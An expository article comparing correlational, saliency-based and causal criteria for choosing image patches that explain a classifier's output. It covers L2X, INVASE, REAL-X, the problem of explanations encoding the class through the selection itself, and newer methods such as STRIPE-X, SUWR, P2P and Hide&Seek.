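# Causal and correlational criteria for choosing the image regions that explain a classifier's output

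## Explaining a classifier's output by a set of pixels

An image classifier is a function that takes the pixels of an image and returns a probability for each class on a fixed list, such as the ten digits or a thousand kinds of object. Most classifiers today are neural networks with millions of fitted numbers, and people can rarely work out from those numbers why a particular scan was classified as "tumour". One family of methods explains the output for each image separately by marking a small part of the image that accounts for it.

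These explanations are post-hoc, meaning that they are produced after the classifier has been trained and do not change it. Often the classifier is also a black box, so the person seeking an explanation can submit images and see the output probabilities but cannot inspect the computation that produces them. Kelly and Chockler (2025), in *Sufficient, Necessary and Complete Causal Explanations in Image Classification*, treat the classifier as a black box, with no access to the network's internals or its gradients (the rates at which the output changes as each pixel changes).

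*Generating Medical Image Counterfactuals using Causal Explanations* (2026) describes a basic test that needs only queries to the classifier. The test masks part of the image, runs the classifier on the result, and checks whether the class changes. If the class stays the same, the visible part is sufficient for the classification. The whole image trivially passes this test, so the definition of an explanation also requires that no smaller set of pixels within the visible part passes.

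### The task: k patches out of d

Chen, Song and colleagues (2018) formalized the task in *Learning to Explain* as instance-wise feature selection. Each image consists of $d$ patches, small blocks of pixels that a method keeps or removes as a unit. The task is to choose, for each image, the $k$ patches that best account for the classifier's output on it, where $k$ is fixed in advance. These form the selected set $S$, and the other $d-k$ patches form the rest, $R$. Ordinary feature selection in statistics chooses one list of useful inputs for the whole data set, whereas instance-wise selection can choose a different set for each image, even for two pictures of a 3.

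Their image experiment used MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, cut down to the 3s and 8s. Each picture measures 28 by 28 pixels, and patches of 4 by 4 pixels divide it into a 7 by 7 grid, so $d=49$. With $k=4$ the number of candidate sets is

$$\binom{49}{4}=\frac{49\cdot 48\cdot 47\cdot 46}{4\cdot 3\cdot 2\cdot 1}=211{,}876.$$

At a thousand queries a second, a computer could try every set of four patches for one small grey image in three and a half minutes. Doing this for all 1,984 test images would take almost five days. Raising $k$ to 8 gives 451 million sets, which would take about five days per image. Choosing 64 single pixels (the same area as four patches) gives around $10^{95}$ sets, which is too many to enumerate. A method therefore needs to search without trying most of the candidates.

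Choosing the best of the 211,876 sets also requires a score, even for someone with five days to test them all. Checking that the class stays the same isn't enough, because many sets can pass that test and it doesn't rank them.

### Counting information in bits

Many of the scores in this field come from information theory and are measured in bits. An observer gains one bit each time an observation rules out half of the probability (*A visual introduction to information theory*, 2022). Here $X_S$ denotes the pixel values inside $S$ and $X_R$ those in the rest of the image, both of which vary from image to image, and $Y$ denotes the class that the model gives. (If the classifier returns 0.9 for "3" and 0.1 for "8", then $Y$ is "3" with probability 0.9 and "8" with probability 0.1.) Four quantities matter, and their standard definitions are in Scarlett's lecture notes, *Information Theory* (2025).

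Entropy is the average uncertainty about $Y$ before anyone looks at the image:

$$H(Y)=\sum_y p(y)\log_2\frac{1}{p(y)}.$$

A classifier that outputs "3" for half of the images and "8" for the other half has an output entropy of 1 bit, while one that always outputs "3" has an entropy of 0. The conditional entropy $H(Y\mid X)$ is the average uncertainty about $Y$ that remains once $X$ is known.

Relative entropy, also called KL divergence, compares two probability distributions $P$ and $Q$ over the same outcomes:

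$$D(P\,\|\,Q)=\sum_y P(y)\log_2\frac{P(y)}{Q(y)}.$$

Suppose $P$ assigns probability 1 to "3", while $Q$ assigns 0.5 each to "3" and "8". Then the relative entropy is $D(P\,\|\,Q)=\log_2(1/0.5)=1$ bit. Relative entropy is never negative and equals zero only when the two distributions are identical. Scarlett warns against treating it as a distance in the strict sense, because the order of the distributions matters. Swapping $P$ and $Q$ here gives infinity, because $P$ assigns zero probability to "8", to which $Q$ assigns 0.5.

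Mutual information is the drop in uncertainty about $Y$ that comes from learning $X$:

$$I(X;Y)=H(Y)-H(Y\mid X)=D\big(P_{XY}\,\|\,P_X\times P_Y\big).$$

The second form measures how far the pair is from independence. If a patch is white or black with equal probability and the output copies it, the pairs (white, white) and (black, black) each have probability 1/2, compared with 1/4 under independence, so the mutual information is $\log_2 2=1$ bit. If the patch and the output are independent, it is 0. If they agree nine times in ten, it is only 0.53 bits.

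Conditional mutual information is the same drop when a third variable $Z$ is already known:

$$I(X;Y\mid Z)=H(Y\mid Z)-H(Y\mid X,Z).$$

The standard illustration is the "exclusive or", which *Quantifying Causal Influences* (Janzing, Balduzzi and colleagues, 2013) uses in its study of how to measure the strength of a cause. Suppose two patches are independently black or white with even odds, and the classifier outputs "A" when they match and "B" when they differ. The first patch alone gives no information about the output, so $I(X_1;Y)=0$. Once the second patch is known, the first determines the output, so $I(X_1;Y\mid X_2)=1$ bit. A score that rates each patch separately by its mutual information with the output would give both patches zero, even though together they fully determine the output.

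A chain rule connects the two kinds of mutual information. Weissman (2024), in *Entropy, Relative Entropy, and Mutual Information*, derives it in a few lines, and for the selected set and the rest it reads

$$I(X_S,X_R;Y)=I(X_R;Y)+I(X_S;Y\mid X_R).$$

The information in the whole image equals the information in the unselected patches alone plus what the selected patches add to it. These quantities are averages over a population of images, so a method that selects a set of patches for one image must have some way to go from the average to the individual case.

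### Seeing a pixel value and setting it

None of the four formulas includes causes. Researchers represent causes with a causal graph, a diagram with a dot for each variable and an arrow from each direct cause to its effect. In the definition that Janzing, Balduzzi and colleagues adopt, an arrow from one variable to another means that intervening on the first changes the distribution of the second even when everything else is held constant. An intervention sets a variable to a value, overriding whatever usually determines it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Models* (2018) gives the example of a gas grill, where the gas level and the igniter determine the flame and the flame cooks the meat. Someone who pours kerosene into the grill and lights it with a match has intervened on the flame. The gas level and the igniter no longer affect the flame, so the arrows into it are removed,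 but the arrow from the flame to the meat remains.

Observing a variable's value differs from setting it. *From Statistical to Causal Learning* (Schölkopf and von Kügelgen, 2022) describes two genes that have the same strong correlation with a trait. One gene causes the trait, while the other shares a common cause with it. Only knocking out the first gene weakens the trait, and no amount of correlational data on either gene alone would have shown which one was the cause.

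Classifiers make the causal side unusually easy. Nobody has to infer the graph from data: the arrows run from the patches to the output, because the function takes no other input. And anyone who can submit an image can intervene, by editing a patch and querying again. What remains is the arithmetic. When someone observes the values $x_S$, the rest of the image varies as it usually does alongside those values:

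$$P(Y\mid x_S)=\sum_{x_R}P(x_R\mid x_S)\,P(Y\mid x_S,x_R).$$

When someone sets $S$ to $x_S$, which the notation of the computer scientist Judea Pearl writes as $do(x_S)$, the rest varies as it would have anyway:

$$P(Y\mid do(x_S))=\sum_{x_R}P(x_R)\,P(Y\mid x_S,x_R).$$

The two criteria differ only in whether they use $P(x_R\mid x_S)$ or $P(x_R)$, but they can give very different results. *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI* (Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum, 2019) gives an example with two bits that also works for patches. Suppose that two patches are always both white or both black, with equal probability, and that the classifier outputs 1 if the first is white and 0 if it is black, ignoring the second. Seeing that the second patch is white tells us that the output is 1, but painting it white tells us nothing about the first patch, so the probability that the output is 1 stays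 at one half. The second patch therefore has one bit of mutual information with the output but no effect on it.

Averaging over images can also hide an effect. In the matching-patches classifier above, painting the first patch white leaves the probability of "A" at one half across all images, because the second patch is still equally likely to be either colour. In any single image, however, the second patch's colour is fixed, so changing the first patch's colour flips the output. This is one reason to ask the causal question with the rest of the image held fixed.

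The question of whether a group of pixels causes a model's output is easy to confuse with the question of whether some feature of the world causes the true label. Vision systems may fail to recognise a cow standing on a beach, as Schölkopf and von Kügelgen note. Suppose one such system answers "cow" for a cow on grass and something else when sand replaces the grass. The grass pixels then cause the output, so an explanation that includes them is correct, even though grass does not turn an animal into a cow. In the world, causation may well run the other way, from the thing to its appearance, as when a tumour causes the bright spot on a scan.

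The methods that select patches address only the first question. Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum stress that $Y$ is "the output of the system and not a property of the external world", and they separate the true features of an object from the numbers fed to the algorithm so that one can change the numbers without changing the features. A selection that falls on the background is therefore not necessarily wrong, since it may accurately show that a bad classifier relies on the background.

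### Post-hoc accuracy

The usual yardstick for a selected set is post-hoc accuracy, the share of images on which the model gives the same class for the selected patches alone as for the whole image. Chen and colleagues introduced it for film reviews, where they kept ten words and replaced all the others with zeros. For images the recipe is the same: record the model's top class on the full image $x$, mask everything in $R$ to get $\tilde{x}_S$, query again and compare. Over $n$ test images,

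$$\text{post-hoc accuracy}=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{x}\mathbf{1}\Big[\arg\max_y P(y\mid x)=\arg\max_y P(y\mid \tilde{x}_S)\Big],$$

where the bracket counts 1 for agreement and 0 otherwise. True labels appear nowhere in the formula, so a classifier that gets every image wrong could still have explanations with a perfect score. On the 3s and 8s, four patches out of 49 gave agreement on 95.8% of the test images.

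That figure is less impressive than it looks because there are only two classes. The model assigns a class even to a blank image, so on an evenly split two-class test set, a selector that chose nothing would agree with the model about half the time. Post-hoc accuracy also ignores confidence. Kelly and Chockler show a picture that a standard network classifies as a washbasin with confidence 0.6. A very small set of its pixels still produces "washbasin" as the top class, which counts as full agreement, but the confidence falls to 0.04.

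### Unit, score, fill-in and search

Covert, Lundberg and Lee (2020), in *Explaining by Removing*, showed that three choices specify each of 26 existing explanation methods: how the method removes inputs, which behaviour of the model it tracks, and how it summarises the results. Methods that return a set of patches are easier to describe with a slightly different split, into a unit, a score, a fill-in and a search. The choices in the original framework can be combined freely, and Covert and colleagues built more than 60 new methods this way. This freedom complicates any comparison between causal and correlational selection, because two methods that differ in their score often differ in another choice too, and that other difference may have produced the better result.

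A unit is a part of the image that the method keeps or removes as a whole. It can be a single pixel, a square patch, or a superpixel (an irregular group of neighbouring pixels). Larger units mean fewer candidates, but they can't trace a thin outline.

The score measures how good a candidate set is. Chen and colleagues' method, L2X, looks for the set with the highest mutual information $I(X_S;Y)$, a purely statistical criterion. In *Instance-wise Causal Feature Selection for Model Interpretation*, Panda, Kancheti and Balasubramanian (2021) instead look for the set with the greatest causal strength, the relative entropy between the original distribution and the one that results from cutting the arrows from $S$ to $Y$.

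The fill-in is whatever replaces the removed pixels, whether a constant, a blur or content from elsewhere. This kind of classifier requires a full-size image, so a method can't leave the pixels out, and every fill-in is an intervention that sets those pixels to some value.

The search finds a high-scoring set without trying every possible set. Some methods train a second network, a selector, which takes an image and outputs the patches in one pass. Others query the classifier repeatedly for each image. *I Am Big, You Are Little; I Am Right, You Are Wrong* (2025) treats exact computation of a minimal sufficient set as intractable and computes an approximately minimal one instead. The problem is hard partly because adding pixels doesn't always help. Kelly and Chockler found a small set of pixels that a network classifies as a ladybug, the same label it gives the full photograph. Adding a handful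 of other pixels from the photograph changed the label to newt.

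## Scoring regions by correlation or saliency

The quickest way to pick $k$ patches is to score each pixel, average the scores within each patch and keep the $k$ patches with the highest averages. This method doesn't score sets of patches as a whole. Panda and colleagues used it to convert two well-known kinds of pixel map into patch selections, to compare them with methods that choose patches directly.

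### Turning a saliency map into a set

The simpler map is the input gradient, often just called a saliency map. For a class $c$ it gives pixel $i$ the score

$$g_i(x)=\left|\frac{\partial P(c\mid x)}{\partial x_i}\right|,$$

the size of the gradient at that pixel. A single backward pass through the network yields the scores of all the pixels at once, although this requires access to the network's internals. The absolute value matters for the averaging step. Without it, a patch in which half the pixels push the probability up and half push it down could average to zero.

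Grad-CAM, the other map, applies to convolutional networks, whose middle layers hold stacks of coarse grids, or channels, that each respond to some visual pattern. Grad-CAM takes the gradient of the class score with respect to each channel and averages it over the grid to get one weight per channel. It then adds up the weighted channels, discards negative values and enlarges the result to the size of the image. The map is smoother than an input gradient but also blurrier, which may be a disadvantage on tiny images. Given four patches of a 3 or an 8, the classifier kept its original answer on 80.4% of images for patches selected using Grad-CAM, 86.8% using the gradient map and 94.2% using L2X.

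A gradient describes the effect of a tiny change to one pixel while every other pixel keeps its value in this particular image. In that sense it is a small intervention, and it has more in common with a causal score than with a correlational one. But removing a patch is a large change, and the slope at one point is a poor guide to large changes. Suppose that the probability of "3" depends on the brightness $x$ of one patch, from 0 for black to 1 for white, as

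$$P(\text{"3"})=\frac{1}{1+e^{-20(x-0.5)}}.$$

When the patch is white, the probability is 0.99995 and the gradient is only 0.0009, so a saliency map gives the patch a low score. But painting the patch black drops the probability to 0.00005. A gradient can also overstate a patch's effect. If the probability is $0.5+0.01\sin(1000x)$, the gradient at $x=0$ is 10, but no change to the patch can move the probability outside the range 0.49 to 0.51. Chen and colleagues make the same distinction between gradient methods, which use an infinitesimal region around the image, and methods that use the finite difference between the image and a reference image.

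A gradient also does not measure dependence across images. In the earlier example, two patches always share a colour and the classifier uses only the first. The gradient for the second patch is zero, although its colour gives one bit of information about the output.

Jethani, Saporta and Ranganath (2023), in *Don't be fooled*, review evidence that adding a constant to every input can change saliency maps dramatically, and that some maps look much the same after the network's parameters are randomised. A map that barely depends on the parameters can't explain what the network computes.

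Even a perfect map can fail at the top-$k$ step, because a single ranking can't give the best set for every $k$. Jethani and colleagues show this with three features. The same problem arises in the matching-patches example if the image has a third patch that agrees with the classifier's output nine times in ten. The third patch is then the best single patch, because it provides 0.53 bits of information about the output and each of the others provides none on its own. But the best pair is the first two patches, which together provide a full bit. Any ranking that puts the third patch on top must keep it when $k$ rises to 2, so it misses this pair.

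### L2X, step by step

L2X scores the whole set instead. An explainer $\mathcal{E}$ is a rule, possibly random, that takes an image and returns $k$ patches, and L2X looks for the rule that maximises

$$I(X_S;Y),\qquad S\sim\mathcal{E}(X).$$

Chen and colleagues get from this average to the single image with a theorem: the best rule picks, for each image $x$ separately, the set

$$S^*(x)=\arg\min_S\;\sum_y P(y\mid x)\,\log\frac{1}{P(y\mid x_S)}.$$

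Here $P(y\mid x)$ is the classifier's output on the full image and $P(y\mid x_S)$ is its average output over all images that have the same pixel values in $S$. If the classifier is certain that an image shows a 3, and it also labels as 3 90% of the images that share its values in one patch, the loss for that patch is $\log_2(1/0.9)=0.15$ bits. The loss is 1 bit for a patch whose values occur equally often in 3s and 8s. So the rule chooses the patches from which an observer could best predict the classifier's output.

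**Bounding the score.** Nobody can compute $P(y\mid x_S)$ for a real classifier, since it involves all the images that share those pixel values. L2X substitutes an approximation $Q_S(y\mid x_S)$, for which

$$I(X_S;Y)=H(Y)+\mathbb{E}\big[\log P(Y\mid X_S)\big]\;\ge\;H(Y)+\mathbb{E}\big[\log Q_S(Y\mid X_S)\big].$$

The gap between the two sides is the average relative entropy between $P$ and $Q$, which can't be negative. $H(Y)$ doesn't depend on the selection because the classifier is fixed, so L2X drops it and maximises the last term. Any increase in that term comes from a better selection, a better approximation or both.

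Strictly, each possible set $S$ needs its own predictor $Q_S$, so choosing four patches out of 49 would require 211,876 predictors. L2X instead uses one neural network for all the sets. This network, the predictor, takes the image with everything outside $S$ set to zero and outputs a probability for each class. It is separate from both the selector and the original classifier.

**Sampling the patches.** Neural networks learn by following gradients, but choosing a patch is all-or-nothing, and a tiny change to the selector's weights usually leaves the choice as it was. The slope is therefore zero almost everywhere. L2X gets around this with the Gumbel-softmax trick, a way to draw a random item that is nearly all-or-nothing but still has a useful slope. The selector assigns probabilities $p_1,\dots,p_d$ to the patches. For each patch the method draws a number $u_i$ uniformly between 0 and 1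 and computes

$$G_i=-\log(-\log u_i),\qquad C_i=\frac{\exp\{(\log p_i+G_i)/\tau\}}{\sum_j\exp\{(\log p_j+G_j)/\tau\}}.$$

The patch with the largest $\log p_i+G_i$ is selected, which happens with probability $p_i$ for each patch. A lower temperature $\tau$ brings the selected patch's weight closer to 1. For example, if three patches have probabilities 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and the uniform random numbers used to compute $G_i$ are 0.3, 0.7 and 0.5, the second patch is selected. At $\tau=1$ the weights are 0.27, 0.54 and 0.19, while at $\tau=0.1$, the value that Chen and colleagues used, they are 0.0009, 0.9991 and 0.00002. To get $k$ patches, L2X makes $k$ independent draws and gives each patch the largest weight it received in any of them. Two draws can select the same patch, so the result may have fewer than $k$ patches.

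**The final loss.** Writing $V(\theta,\zeta)$ for these weights, where $\theta$ stands for the selector's parameters and $\zeta$ for the random draws, L2X trains the selector and the predictor $g_\alpha$ together to maximise

$$\mathbb{E}_{X,\zeta}\Big[\sum_y P(y\mid X)\,\log g_\alpha\big(V(\theta,\zeta)\odot X,\;y\big)\Big],$$

where $\odot$ multiplies each pixel by the weight of its patch. Training needs only images and the classifier's output probabilities on them. Afterwards L2X drops the randomness, ranks the patches by the selector's scores and keeps the top $k$. This is a ranking again, but the user trains a new selector for each $k$, so the best pair need not contain the best single patch. The selector's single pass also saves the thousands of queries that some other methods need for each image.

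For the 3s and 8s, Chen and colleagues trained a small convolutional classifier that classified 99.7% of the test images correctly. They then trained a three-layer selector and a two-layer predictor on 11,982 images. The selector outputs a 7 by 7 grid of weights, which the method enlarges to 28 by 28 and multiplies by the image. Four patches chosen this way gave the 95.8% agreement.

It is less clear how reliably L2X finds the right features. Chen and colleagues also tested it on synthetic data where the label depends on the product of two inputs, neither of which is informative alone, and it was among the best methods there. In *Hide&Seek*, Ellinson, Afshar and Cripps (2026) ran L2X on a similar problem with eleven inputs and found that it picked only 30% of the relevant ones, compared with 18% for choosing two inputs at random. Chen and colleagues explained a trained network, while Ellinson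 and colleagues trained the methods on noisy labels, so this is not a direct failure to replicate, but it suggests that L2X is sensitive to how it is trained.

### INVASE and the size of the set

L2X requires the user to fix $k$, and every image gets the same number of patches. INVASE, which Yoon, Jordon and van der Schaar introduced soon afterwards, removes this restriction. It minimises

$$\mathbb{E}\Big[D\big(P(Y\mid X)\,\|\,P(Y\mid X_S)\big)\Big]+\lambda\,\mathbb{E}\big[|S|\big],$$

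where $|S|$ is the number of selected features and $\lambda$ is a price per feature. The first term looks like a new score but is really the old one. For a fixed set,

$$I(X_S;Y)+\mathbb{E}\Big[D\big(P(Y\mid X)\,\|\,P(Y\mid X_S)\big)\Big]=I(X;Y),$$

and the right-hand side doesn't depend on the selection. Making the relative entropy small is the same as making the mutual information large. The change is in the second term. A patch is worth including only if it improves the prediction by more than $\lambda$, so an easy image can get two patches and a hard one ten.

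The selector in INVASE gives each feature its own probability of being included, and an independent coin flip decides whether to include it. These choices stay all-or-nothing during training. INVASE samples selections at random and makes the successful ones more likely. A second predictor, which receives the full image, provides the baseline for success. Ellinson and colleagues timed a typical run on 10,000 samples with eleven inputs at 79 minutes, compared with three seconds for L2X.

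A descendant, *SMILE* (2026), selects features from several kinds of medical data at once. It adds a penalty on $I(X;\tilde X)$, the information that the selected features $\tilde X$ carry about the whole input. In the motivating example, two pairs of features have about the same mutual information with the output, so INVASE's first term cannot distinguish between them. The penalty favours the pair that carries less information about the rest of the input.

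### Passing the class through the position

The most serious problem with L2X and INVASE comes from training the selector and predictor together. In *Have We Learned to Explain?*, Jethani, Sudarshan and colleagues (2021) trained L2X on all ten MNIST digits and let it select a single pixel per image. Its predictor still identified 96.0% of the test digits, although no single pixel contains enough information to identify digits that accurately. A network given the whole image identified 97.8%.

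The pixel's location carried the information. The selector takes the whole image as input, so it can identify the digit. If it then picks one pixel for every 0, another for every 1 and so on, the predictor only has to learn which location goes with which digit. Joint training reinforces this arrangement, which Jethani and colleagues call encoding, because it makes the predictions accurate.

They also prove that one feature can be enough. Suppose that the label is a deterministic function of the image, that there are $K$ classes and $D$ features, and that the mask value is one that no real feature can take, so the predictor can always tell which features are present. The number of different selections with at most $j$ features is

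$$\sum_{i=0}^{j}\binom{D}{i}.$$

Once this number reaches $K$, the selector can assign a different selection to each class, and a predictor that looks up the class from the selection makes no errors. With $j=1$ the sum is $D+1$, so one feature suffices whenever $K\le D$. MNIST has 785 such selections for ten digits. A larger selection would predict no better and incur a larger size penalty, so a perfectly trained system never selects more than one feature. A similar argument applies to uncertain labels if each selection stands for a list of class probabilities. Four patches out of 49 allow 211,876 selections, which can encode 17.7 bits, while the output of a two-class model carries at most one bit.

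The L2X derivation has a gap here. The theorem about the best rule takes $P(y\mid x_S)$ to be the distribution of outputs among all images with those pixel values. But the predictor trains only on images for which the selector chose $S$, so it learns the distribution among those images. The two distributions are equal if the choice of $S$ gives no information about the class beyond the pixel values in $S$, and the loss does not require this.

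The 95.8% agreement on the 3s and 8s came from the original classifier, which had never been trained alongside the selector and so had no opportunity to learn a code. The result on MNIST therefore doesn't mean that this agreement is an artefact. A separate concern is that the classifier had also never been trained on mostly blank images. The experiments also chose their set sizes differently. Jethani and colleagues tried several values of $k$ and kept the smallest one whose accuracy was within 5% of the full network's, and a method that encodes well will pass that test with very few features.

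The penalty in *SMILE* would not prevent encoding by itself either. A pixel location that stands for one of ten digits carries about $\log_2 10=3.3$ bits, far less than a patch that shows part of the digit, so a penalty on the information passed to the predictor would, if anything, favour encoding the digit in the pixel location.

A subtler version of this problem affects features that only determine which other features matter. Jethani and colleagues give the example of a patient with chest pain. An abnormal level of troponin, a marker of heart injury, means that heart imaging best predicts the risk of death, while a normal level means that a chest X-ray may be more useful. A good explanation would include the troponin level in both cases. But a jointly trained selector can omit it and select only the heart image or the X-ray, because the predictor can infer the troponin result from which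 of the two it receives. Omitting troponin uses one fewer feature without reducing accuracy, so the explanation without it scores higher.

This happens in practice. Each example in the standard test data consists of eleven random numbers, and the sign of the eleventh decides which of the others determine the label. Across three such data sets, L2X selected the eleventh number in 24%, 31% and 62% of cases, and INVASE in 41%, 47% and 38%. Ellinson and colleagues describe a related trick that uses the mask value. If a system replaces the eleventh number with zero whenever it is positive, the predictor can learn that zero means "positive", so the system needs to select the number only in the other half of cases. According to their theory, a system can omit it at least 50% of the time. In their experiments, INVASE selected it about 51% of the time and L2X about 58%.

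### Training the predictor on random masks

Jethani and colleagues' remedy is to make the masks in the predictor's training data uninformative. For every training image, a fair coin flip decides whether to keep each feature, regardless of what the image shows:

$$\max_{\eta}\;\mathbb{E}_{x,y}\,\mathbb{E}_{r_i\sim\text{Bernoulli}(0.5)}\big[\log q(y\mid m(x,r);\eta)\big],$$

where $m(x,r)$ is the image with the dropped features masked. The mask $r$ is now independent of the label, so the predictor can't learn a code from it. With enough data and capacity it converges to the true distribution of the label given the visible values, for every possible subset. EVAL-X uses such a predictor to grade selections from any method. REAL-X uses one to train a new selector, with the same price per feature as INVASE.

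The table gives the MNIST results. BASE-X is a control that shares REAL-X's optimisation method but trains the selector and predictor jointly.

| Method | Accuracy of its own predictor | Accuracy under EVAL-X |
|---|---|---|
| REAL-X | 93.8% | 86.7% |
| L2X, one pixel | 96.0% | 11.4% |
| INVASE | 93.1% | 50.3% |
| BASE-X | 92.8% | 56.9% |

Guessing among ten digits gets about 10%, so the pixel L2X selected carried almost no information about the digit apart from its location. The comparison between REAL-X and BASE-X is the most convincing part, because their own predictors do about equally well and the two methods differ mainly in the joint training. REAL-X also selected the eleventh number every time on the synthetic data, but it selected more irrelevant features. These made up 10.7% of its selections on the first data set, compared with 1.3% for INVASE.

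Jethani and colleagues repeated the comparison on 5,600 chest X-rays, half of them from patients with an enlarged heart, with each method selecting blocks of 16 by 16 pixels. L2X's own predictor got 75.0% right, but EVAL-X got only 54.0% from the same blocks, not much better than chance. Two radiologists then ranked the four methods' selections on 50 X-rays by whether they contained enough information for a diagnosis. The panel was small, but REAL-X came far ahead with an average rank of 1.08, compared with 2.29 for BASE-X, 2.85 for INVASE and 3.57 for L2X.

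The main weakness of EVAL-X is that a network can be trained on only a tiny fraction of the possible masks. When each of 784 pixels is kept with probability 1/2, a training mask keeps 392 pixels on average, with a standard deviation of 14, and masks that keep a single pixel essentially never occur. The 11.4% therefore comes from a network used far outside its training conditions, and it would probably have been poor even for a well-chosen pixel. Jethani and colleagues checked EVAL-X against 2,048 separate models, one for each subset of the eleven synthetic features, and the scores differed by at most 0.027 on a scale where guessing gets 0.5 and perfection gets 1. That result is reassuring for eleven features but much less so for hundreds.

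Random masking also leaves the score correlational. In the earlier example, the classifier uses only the first of two identical patches. A predictor trained on random masks correctly learns that either patch predicts the output, so REAL-X's score does not favor the patch that the classifier uses.

Saliency maps can also leak information about the class. Grad-CAM and many similar methods draw a separate map for each class. *Don't be fooled* shows that the top pixels of such a map can make its class look more likely than the full image does, because the map gives low scores to evidence for other classes. In one of its examples, a hospital note includes the phrase "denies chest pain". The full note might give a 55% chance of readmission, but a selection that drops the word "denies" could suggest 80%. When Jethani and colleagues generated maps for the true class on retinal photographs, heart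 traces and medical notes, the parts of the input selected by many methods scored better than the full input.

The proposed alternative prefers selections that keep the entire output distribution close to the original, as measured by relative entropy. It did best on the retinal images, where Grad-CAM came last of ten methods. On the heart traces, however, Grad-CAM nearly matched REAL-X, the best method there, so the size of this problem seems to depend heavily on the data.

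### What counts as encoding

"More accurate than the selected pixels could allow" is a description, not a definition, and it depends on someone's judgement about what pixels could allow. Puli, Nguyen and Ranganath (2024), in *Explanations that reveal all through the definition of encoding*, replaced it with a statement about conditional dependence. Let $E_S$ be 1 if the method selects exactly the set $S$ and 0 otherwise. The method encodes if, with positive probability, it returns selections for which

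$$Y\not\perp E_S\mid X_S=x_S.$$

In words, learning that the method chose these patches changes the probability of the label even for someone who already knows what the patches contain. Both the single-pixel example and the missing-troponin example meet this condition.

The definition exposes a limit of EVAL-X, which Puli and colleagues demonstrate with three fair coin flips $a$, $b$ and $c$. When $c=1$ the label copies $a$ with probability 0.9, and when $c=0$ it copies $b$ with probability 0.9. Consider a method that may select only one flip and always selects the one that the label copies. It encodes, because the choice reveals $c$. EVAL-X ignores the choice and predicts from the value alone, which matches the label with probability 0.7 (the average of 0.9 and 0.5). The selected value actually matches it 90% of the time, so the average surprise, meaning the average of $\log_2(1/q)$ for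 the probability $q$ given to the true label, is

$$0.9\log_2\frac{1}{0.7}+0.1\log_2\frac{1}{0.3}=0.64\text{ bits}.$$

A method that always selects $a$ doesn't encode, but its average surprise is 0.88 bits, so EVAL-X ranks the encoding method higher. Selecting $c$ together with the relevant flip would beat both, at 0.47 bits, but the limit of one flip rules it out. Puli and colleagues prove in general that the best possible selection under EVAL-X never encodes, but that below the optimum an encoding selection can outrank one that doesn't encode. Explanations are short by design, so in practice they are usually below the optimum.

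Puli and colleagues' own score, STRIPE-X, subtracts a penalty proportional to the mutual information between $E_S$ and the label given the selected values. In the coin example that information is 0.15 bits, and with their penalty weight of 20, the encoding method scores far below the non-encoding one. But the penalty has to be estimated from data, and such a large weight magnifies estimation errors, so a non-encoding method can score lower by chance.

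They also built an image test from photographs of cats and dogs. Each image has four patches: two show a colour and two show an animal, and the colour determines which animal gives the label. When they limited REAL-X to one patch, it selected the relevant animal and left out the colour on every image in the data set. REAL-X therefore encodes too, because its selector uses the colour to choose the patch but omits it from the explanation, even though its predictor can't decode information from the mask.

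Oosterhuis, Lyu and Anand (2024), in *Local Feature Selection without Label or Feature Leakage*, reached a similar verdict from a stricter definition. They require that a selection reveal nothing extra about the label or about the values of the unselected features. They show that this holds if and only if the probability of choosing a set depends solely on the values inside it:

$$P(\text{choose }S\mid x)=P(\text{choose }S\mid x_S).$$

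A test of existing methods used ten binary features with a known formula for the label, and compared each method's accuracy with the best that a leak-free method could reach using the same number of features. L2X, INVASE, REAL-X and TabNet all exceeded this limit. TabNet predicted the label perfectly from two features, which only leakage could explain, since the formula depends on all ten.

If all combinations of feature values can occur, a leak-free method that selects exactly one feature must ignore the image when choosing it. Suppose an image has two patches, each black or white, and the method always selects the first patch when it is white. The second patch then has no chance of selection in those images, whatever its colour. But under the condition, the second patch's chance may depend only on its own colour, so it must be zero in every image. The method therefore selects the first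 patch even when it is black.

Oosterhuis and colleagues accept this and build a method, SUWR, around it. SUWR reveals features in rounds. It makes the first choice without seeing any of the image, bases each later choice only on what earlier rounds have revealed, and cannot undo a choice. These restrictions reduce accuracy less than one might expect. On Fashion-MNIST, a set of small pictures of clothing, SUWR did better with six patches of 3 by 3 pixels than a method that picks the same patches for every image did with ten. REAL-X did worse than either.

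For explaining a fixed classifier, the condition still seems too strict. If a scan has a tumour in one corner, a useful selector should select that corner, which requires looking at the whole scan first. A viewer who knows how the selector works then learns something from the location as well as from the pixels. That is harmless as long as the grade depends on the pixels alone. Puli and colleagues' definition is more permissive, since it rules out a selection only when the choice adds information about the label beyond the visible values. This also explains why researchers disagree about REAL-X. Ellinson and colleagues list it as free of leakage because its predictor can't exploit the mask, while the other two groups count what the selector's choice reveals.

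### Successors in 2025 and 2026

Vandenhirtz and Vogt (2025), in *From Pixels to Perception*, found a simpler reason to distrust accuracy as evidence for a selection. They trained a classifier on CIFAR-10 (small photographs of ten kinds of object) using only an evenly spaced grid of 20% of the pixels. It reached 94.6% accuracy, against 95.8% with all the pixels. REAL-X, which selects its pixels, reached 90.4%. On ImageNet, which has a thousand classes, keeping a grid of half the pixels lowered accuracy by about half a percentage point. The grid does not explain any image, but accuracy stays high because neighbouring pixels are so similar that the remaining ones still show the whole object.

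Soft masks have a related flaw. They dim pixels instead of removing them, so a network can still use pixels that look dark to a person. COMET, one of the methods in the comparison, reached 88.4% accuracy on a ten-class set of photographs. When Vandenhirtz and Vogt inverted its masks, dimming the supposedly important pixels and keeping the rest, accuracy was 88.0%.

Vandenhirtz and Vogt's own method, P2P, keeps or removes entire superpixels, adding more until the classifier is confident enough, so the size of the set varies between images. It reached 94.5% on CIFAR-10 with about a fifth of each image. Because superpixels are larger units, the selector can't choose the evenly spaced grid. But P2P trains its classifier on the selector's own masks, which is what allowed L2X to encode, and the outline of a few superpixels could well reveal the object's shape. Their faithfulness test would have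 difficulty detecting this because it uses the same classifier.

Ellinson and colleagues keep the joint training and change the mask instead. Their method, Hide&Seek, gives each feature a weight $m_i$ between 0 and 1 and feeds the predictor

$$z_i=m_i x_i+(1-m_i)\hat x_i,$$

where $\hat x_i$ is a random draw from the values that the feature takes across the data. No fixed value marks a missing feature, so there is nothing as simple as a zero to use as a code. The random draw also drowns out a feature with a low weight, which mere dimming does not. On the synthetic data with the deciding eleventh number, Hide&Seek's median run selected that number 100% of the time, and the method trained in five seconds, compared with 76 for REAL-X.

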